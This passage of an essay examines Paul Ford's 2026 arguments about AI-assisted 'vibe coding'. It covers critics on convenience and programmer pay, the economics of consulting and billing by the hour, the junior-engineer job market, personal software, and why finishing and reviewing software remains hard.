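The political scientist Dave Karpf, in *You Can't Make Me Vibecode*, doubts that most people want this power. He wrote at about the same time as Ford and does not mention him, but his argument bears directly on Ford's prediction that people will stop waiting for the software industry. Karpf recalls a 1999 essay by the novelist Neal Stephenson that compared Linux, a free operating system, to a free tank and Windows to a station wagon. Karpf found the case for Linux convincing but never got around to learning it. Linux came to run much of the web, but most people's relationship with their computers did not change.

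Karpf asked his students whether they had ideas for apps to vibe code. One eventually suggested a program to organise her closet, like the one in the film *Clueless*, then said she would rather just download it. Karpf concludes that enthusiasts are offering empowerment to people who want convenience. The journalist Matthew Yglesias came to a similar view after five months, writing in a since-deleted tweet that Willison (2026) preserved that he wanted professional companies to use AI to make better, cheaper software and sell it to him.

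A class of students is a small sample, and Ford's friend at the nonprofit has to produce reports, which is a stronger motive than wanting a tidy closet. An office may also need only one person who enjoys making tools for everyone else. Still, Karpf makes a good case against expecting a billion people to take up vibe coding. If he is right, programmers have somewhat less to fear, because the public will keep paying others to make its software.

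### Pay and layoffs

Anil Dash made the fullest argument about labor in December 2025, more than two months before Ford's essay. He argued that investors had put billions of dollars into AI coding to reduce programmers' power and pay. Programmers had been among the best-paid workers in history, and some had used their position to push for better conditions and more responsible employers. Dash noted that US companies had laid off more than half a million tech workers since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and that job listings for software engineers had fallen to a five-year low.

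Dash (2026), in *What do coders do after AI?*, offers no direct evidence of the investors' motive, and they had a more ordinary one, since companies will pay well for a tool that writes code. The layoffs are also weak evidence, because the total covers all tech workers and goes back to a time when AI could do much less programming. Dash concedes that many companies use AI as a pretext for cuts their owners already wanted. But his prediction about pay doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Ford made much the same prediction when he wrote that he could no longer employ most of his former designers and coders, because he would not know how to charge clients for their hours.

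In the same March 2026 post, written when the count of layoffs had reached 700,000, Dash divides programmers into two groups. The larger group took up coding as a stable, well-paid job, and he expects those programmers to be devastated. The smaller, more visible group codes for pleasure on nights and weekends, often since childhood, and its members may survive the change but lose a craft they love. Dash puts himself in the smaller group, and Ford clearly belongs there too. Most people who blog about programming probably do as well, so the warm reception came largely from those with less to lose. Dash wants programmers to use AI tools to build independent projects, though he admits that this will not make up for all the lost jobs.

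### Ford's replies

Ford wrote two pieces about the essay within a week. The Slashdot commenters were already reading extracts from the first, a post on Aboard's blog, so it was not a reply to them. He was convinced that AI could speed up software development without "deprofessionalizing" it entirely, and could turn it into "a more accessible craft". Jobs that used to cost hundreds of thousands of dollars might cost hundreds, and "you, or your cousin" might be able to do them.

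The word "craft" partly answers the objections about quality. People have to learn a craft, so Ford is not promising a safe medical dashboard to anyone who can type a sentence. But he also says that the tools arrived "with no guidance or manual", and he doesn't explain who will teach the cousin about permission checks. With this phrase, Ford also concedes Dash's point about pay, because if a craft becomes more accessible, more people can practise it, and they will earn less unless demand keeps up. The objection that Ford's convictions are tied to his business also stands, since the post appeared on the company's own blog.

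The second piece, Ftrain's *Leading thoughts*, is about how readers responded. Ford says he wrote for the Times "with deep inner reluctance", because he thought something big was coming and wanted ordinary people to be prepared. Most readers were nice about it, but others "need their screech". This reminded him of a small museum he had visited 30 years earlier, where the owner threw moldy flatbread into a pond and a mass of eel-like fish fought over it so viciously that some ended up suffocating on top of the bread.

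Ford soon added a passage about a thread on MetaFilter, a discussion site where he had held an account for 25 years. The passage appears in Ftrain's *20 Most Recent*. Some members insulted him, and some said no personal website could cost $25,000. "Wait until I show you the taxonomy manager," he answered. According to Ford, several developers in the thread said the same thing had happened to them, and everyone ignored them. He closed his MetaFilter account.

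Ford had some reason to be annoyed. Dash had complained in September 2025 that scathing rants had done nothing to slow AI's adoption, though he agreed with nearly every common criticism of it (quoted in Willison, 2025). But rudeness doesn't make a criticism wrong, and "Leading thoughts" doesn't address insecure code, pay or Aboard.

On 8 March, Ford put his revived timeline project, Unscroll, on the web, which let doubters judge one of his side projects for themselves. He introduced it as "something totally broken". It had a timeline of Bach's life with recordings of many of his works, but a good deal of the site didn't function. Ford wrote that he would "rather talk about work in particular than vibecoding in general". He wanted to discuss what AI had made cheap, what was still expensive and how to filter the results for accuracy.

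## Ford since March 2026: pricing, expertise and finishing software

Ford had the idea for Unscroll about fifteen years before he put it online, and Claude did a lot to revive it. Claude wrote programs to pull dates out of Wikipedia, where the page for each year has a slightly different layout, and found 90,000 dated quotations in Wikiquote. On Ftrain, Ford called such jobs "conceptually still very difficult but practically much easier". But he wrote that Unscroll was "not a good product yet and may never be". He found that LLMs were excellent at simple views of a database, but he had to think hard to keep the system coherent once it had several views of the same data.

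Since then Ford has set out his views mostly in interviews and on the podcast he shares with Ziade. By June, Ziade (2026), in *Maybe the Valley could listen a little*, was quoting "I have good news. Product is still hard" as his partner's refrain. Ford uses "product" to mean deciding what to make and getting it right for the people who will use it. He gave the same answer in Future Around & Find Out's *So what even is “real” software anyway?*, a podcast interview that followed the Times essay, when the host asked what AI would never be great at. Aboard sells help with this work, so it benefits if the work stays hard.

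### Paying for hours

Consultancies that bill by the hour earn less when they work faster. Suppose a firm has ten people who each bill 1,500 hours a year at $150 an hour. It takes in $2.25 million, and if salaries and rent cost $1.8 million, it keeps $450,000. If AI halves the hours each project takes and the firm finds no new clients, it takes in $1.125 million and loses $675,000, unless it cuts staff. It could double its rate to $300, but clients compare rates. It could also charge a fixed price per project and profit from the hours it saves, until a competitor with the same tools offers a lower price.

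Ford and Ziade discussed this problem in September 2025, in an episode called "The Billable Hour is Dead", though the discussion was more cautious than the title. In its notes for the episode, Aboard (2026) suggested that it was too early to write off McKinsey, the strategy consultancy, and asked whether such firms could still charge their old rates if AI let them cut staff or work faster.

Aboard still relied on people to finish its projects. In July 2025 the partners had devoted an episode to the human side of the company, including the client management that agencies have always done and a new job called "Solution Engineer". This work doesn't get much faster when software assembles an application in five minutes. Weeks of conversation are also harder to justify to a client than months of programming, because the application already seems to exist.

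In March 2026, a potential client didn't know what to make of a prototype that Ford had quickly vibe-coded after skipping the usual steps. He described the pattern more fully the next month in Channels with Peter Kafka's *AI Can Make Software Now. That Changes Everything, with Paul Ford* (2026), an interview with a Business Insider journalist. Instead of sending a proposal in bullet points, Ford would build what the client had been talking about, with a database and screens to click through. He would then hear nothing for about three weeks, until the client said something like, "that's really weird that you did that. We should talk."

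Ford's explanation is that "humans can't metabolize this rate of change". A simpler explanation may be that a prototype, unlike a proposal, doesn't tell a client what the work involves or what it will cost. Ford told Kafka that he would never trust one of these quick prototypes, so most of the important work was still to come, but the client could not see it on the screen. Anyone who guessed that the prototype had taken an evening would also wonder what else they were paying for. When people see an app that looks finished, they often scramble to find the catch, a reaction Ford calls "the great search for the asterisk". He told Future Around & Find Out that prototypes were changing how agencies pitch and price their work, and that pricing was "very unresolved".

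In April he and Ziade turned to the big consulting firms. The chief executive of PricewaterhouseCoopers had told employees to adopt AI, and Ford and Ziade called the result the "AI consulting paradox": consultants have to bring AI to their clients to show that they are worth paying, but doing so may make them less necessary. A firm that holds back will lose clients to competitors that use AI.

Ford had already asked Claude Code for a "mild bearish" forecast of the consulting industry, with short stories about the employees, according to Every's *Transcript* of his interview with Shipper. In the forecast, McKinsey's revenue fell from $16 billion in 2024 to $4 billion by 2035, or about 12% a year. One fictional consultant, Alexandra, billed $800 an hour until clients could get analysis 90 to 95% as good for 1% of the price. Another, Rahul, took a buyout from Accenture at 45 and started a small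 firm to help companies with the human side of adopting AI.

Ford warned that the numbers in the forecast were guesses. He showed it to somebody at one of the firms, who said the numbers were a little wrong and then, after a pause, "Interesting." But Shipper pointed out that a slightly different prompt would have produced an equally convincing story about consultants prospering, and Ford agreed that he had been looking at "a mirror of my anxiety". The forecast is therefore mainly evidence of what Ford feared at the end of 2025.

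By April, however, Ford was telling Kafka that consultants were "really busy" and that their firms' numbers were going up, when "we all thought they might be doing pretty bad". Accenture had agreed with Anthropic to have 30,000 people certified to work with Claude, about 5% of the workforce Ford had worried about in November. Companies did not know what to do about AI and were paying consultants for advice.

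It is unclear how long that will last, since companies will need less advice once they get used to the tools. AI companies have also started to compete for the work. Ziade noticed in June that they were hiring "forward deployed engineers", who sit with customers to learn what they need, and he called this old-school consulting in new packaging. A busy firm can still hire fewer people. When Kafka suggested that companies might be passing over new graduates, Ford agreed.

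### Taste and the junior programmer

Ford bases his optimism for individual programmers on the difference in speed between coding and thinking. In a conversation that Woolery wrote up for Design Better, he said thinking might even have become slower, "because there's so much more product to work through" (*The Roundup*, 2026).

Sorting through all that product takes what Ford calls taste. In Woolery's summary, when AI makes things easy to produce, the scarce skill is recognising which are good, explaining why, and pulling the work back when the machine takes it in the wrong direction. Design Better went further in its introduction to the episode, suggesting that taste might now matter more than technical skill.

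Ford's own stories don't support such a clean separation. He told Kafka that he kept falling back on 20 years of accumulated knowledge, such as which kinds of database suit which problems. In the spring he was building a tool that had to attach real web links to ideas, and he switched to Google's Gemini for that part because Claude couldn't do it. Gemini returned about 20 links to Bloomberg articles that did not exist. Ford discovered this by clicking on them, which took only healthy suspicion. But he also worked out that he had forgotten to tell Gemini to search the web, so it had produced text that looked like links. A person with excellent taste and no idea how LLMs work would have known that the result was bad but not why.

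He had also softened his view that prompting stops programmers from learning, which he had expressed in *Bad Vibes Coding*. He told Kafka that he had learned more about coding in three or four months than he ever knew before. He was using Claude to program FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits can be rearranged by code. He still did not really understand them, but he estimated that he knew five times more than when he started. He did not consider a project done until its maker could explain what it was doing. He conceded that many people would just be glad it worked, and he didn't mind that for his own chips, which only make synthesizer noises. But FPGAs are also critical to high-frequency trading, and he thought somebody there should know what was going on inside them.

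Ford's rule at work is that everybody has to read the code. Even this had become strange, because colleagues were handing in working programs that had passed automated tests but that nobody had read. He described reviewers asking, "What am I reviewing?" He also asked whether companies still needed junior engineers if a senior could do so much more, or senior engineers if a product manager could produce code all day. His only answer was that companies should not lay off their whole engineering team.

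Employment data suggest that beginners are struggling most. Laurie Voss, a technologist whose advice on LLMs Ford had recommended to Kafka, examined US labor statistics in July. In *We are all Product Engineers now* (2026), Voss described a "savaged" job market for beginners and a growing one for experienced programmers. This doesn't prove that AI was responsible. Ford thought some companies were laying people off because they had hired too many earlier, and such companies may well cut beginner hiring first. But the pattern is what we would expect from Ford's account. It also complicates his remark in the Times that he had become less valuable, because employers seem to want more people with his experience, even though his old projects may sell for less.

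It also exposes a gap in the argument for taste. People learn to judge software by making a lot of it, usually badly at first and with guidance from someone better. If companies hire only people who already have that judgment, they will eventually run out of candidates. The consultancy Thoughtworks raised a similar concern after a retreat on the future of software development, and Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, lists "a real apprenticeship crisis" among its headline findings. Ford comes closest to an answer when he discusses his 14-year-old son, who wants to learn to program. Ford still thinks he should, and expects AI to teach him far faster than a book could, provided he wants to learn and doesn't just slop together a bad game. Learning this way may produce good programmers, but it doesn't replace the wages of a junior job.

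### Software for one person

In the Times essay, Ford expected people without technical training to watch some videos and make their own software, but two months later he advised Kafka not to bother trying.

Kafka said he couldn't think of anything to make except an app that would tell him how great he was. Ford replied that some people see the world as a set of "product-shaped problems" and others don't, and that a good journalist has no particular reason to start. "You should just call a guy like me," he said. He thought people who did have an idea, such as a to-do list that quacked like a duck or a searchable archive of their podcasts, could build it, though they "might need a buddy".

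Ford had made the opposite mistake as an early web writer in his twenties, when he was convinced that everyone who wanted to publish online would learn to program and build their own system. Instead they waited for LiveJournal, Blogger and WordPress, which gave them a box to type in.

Ford now expects something similar for office software. His friend at the immigration nonprofit, whose reports appear in the Times passage that Mill quotes, has to copy and paste data every month or quarter to get her funding renewed. Ford told Kafka that she will probably type a request for the report into a box in Salesforce, or whatever system she already uses, and get it. She won't think of this as coding. He considered this more transformative than the coding tools.

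This is a more believable future for her than six months of tutorials, and it brings Ford close to Karpf's view that most people want convenience. It is also safer, because she would not have to invent rules about who may see which record. A system like Salesforce already has them. But the money goes to the company that owns the system. If Ford is right, much of the unmet demand he described in the Times will be met by new features in existing products, leaving small firms and newly trained amateurs with less work than he hoped.

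Some people do make their own software and are delighted with it. In May the writer and photographer Craig Mod described on the Aboard podcast how he used Claude to build a version of Quicken, the personal finance program, that suited his complicated taxes. Ford and Ziade asked how likely a non-technologist was to manage the same thing, a fair question given that Mod describes himself as a "software supertaster". Scheinfeldt (2026), in *Vibe coding, one year later*, subtitled "I may never buy an app again," writes that he had logged his swimming for years in an app that turned typed notes into data. When its developers began to retire it, he used Claude to build a replacement that could also record his gym workouts.

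Both men started from a product somebody else had designed. Scheinfeldt had long used an app that let swimmers type their sets in plain language, so he already knew that they liked this and what the app lacked. Ford also copied existing products, Owncast and the TR-808 drum machine. If thinking is now the slow part of making software, copying a familiar program is fast partly because someone else has already done the thinking. Both men were also their own customers, so there were no other users to misunderstand the result or complain about it.

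In August, Ford argued that complaints are an essential part of making real software. In podcast remarks that Nielsen quotes, he told people who make software with a prompt to "think of that as consumption", because they are satisfying themselves rather than a user. He said they can tell it is consumption "because it's not miserable enough", whereas real software brings emails from people who dislike the latest changes.

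The warning is too harsh on Scheinfeldt, who needed a swimming log and has one. It makes more sense as advice to anyone who wants to sell an app, and perhaps to Ford himself, who had spent a happy weekend the previous November working on five projects without any unhappy users. Unhappy users help improve software by reporting problems that its maker would never have noticed, and a person who prompts alone at night doesn't hear from them.

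### Getting it finished

Ford told Kafka that AI had made the clerical part of finishing software much easier, such as putting a website on a server or getting an app through Apple's submission process. But he said that making "something really good that people like" was "just as hard as it was before". He recalled, without being sure of the figure, that App Store submissions had risen by about 30% in a year.

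Reviewers have noticed the increase. In October the journalist Glenn Fleishman wrote in Six Colors' *Sorry, new developers, it’s vibecodetown* (2026) that he was getting three to five emails a day promoting new apps for Apple devices, and that his colleague Jason Snell was getting dozens. Ford's ship risk has fallen for these developers, in the sense that they released something, but now they have to get someone to look at it.

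Lasting successes are harder to find. Brodzinski (2026), in *You (Still) Can't Vibe-Code a Product*, revisited companies that the vibe-coding platform Lovable had promoted as success stories. After two months, one company, Quicktables, had reported sales at a rate of €90,000 a year. Its founders have since sold it quietly, and Brodzinski considers it finished. Most young companies fail however they write their code, so a few disappointing ones are weak evidence against the method. Some successes are also missed because people don't call a product vibe-coded when experienced engineers build it with coding agents and check the results.

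In May, Ford took Ziade through a report on large organisations by Thoughtworks and CircleCI, which sells tools for building and testing software automatically. By Aboard's account of the episode, the amount of code had risen dramatically across organisations, but only 5% were seeing real gains. Most were struggling with errors and bugs, and were less productive than before they introduced AI. Ford concluded that "the advantages of this technology are not equally distributed."

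The result fits the complaint on Slashdot that more code means a longer queue for review. Fowler lists a similar conclusion from the Thoughtworks retreat in July, that the bottleneck has moved from generating code to verifying it. Both companies make money by helping clients with such problems, so some caution is warranted. Many of the organisations may also have had poor tools. Ford told Kafka in April that a lot of big companies still kept out the best coding agents and gave their programmers only limited access to Microsoft's Copilot. The 5% may rise as that changes, but an agent that writes more code will not help companies that already struggle to check it.

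Agents may also get better at checking code. In September, Voss described them in *We are all Product Engineers now* as very good at writing code but mediocre at reviewing, testing and running it. Voss assumed this was temporary, since nothing about those jobs seems beyond an agent, but called that a very big assumption. If it holds, the queue for review should shrink, and many more than 5% of organisations could benefit. Voss doesn't expect AI to take over working out what people want, which is much the same job Ford means when he says that product is still hard. Ford's silent clients are a small example of the difficulty, because they had a working prototype to click on and still took about three weeks to reply.
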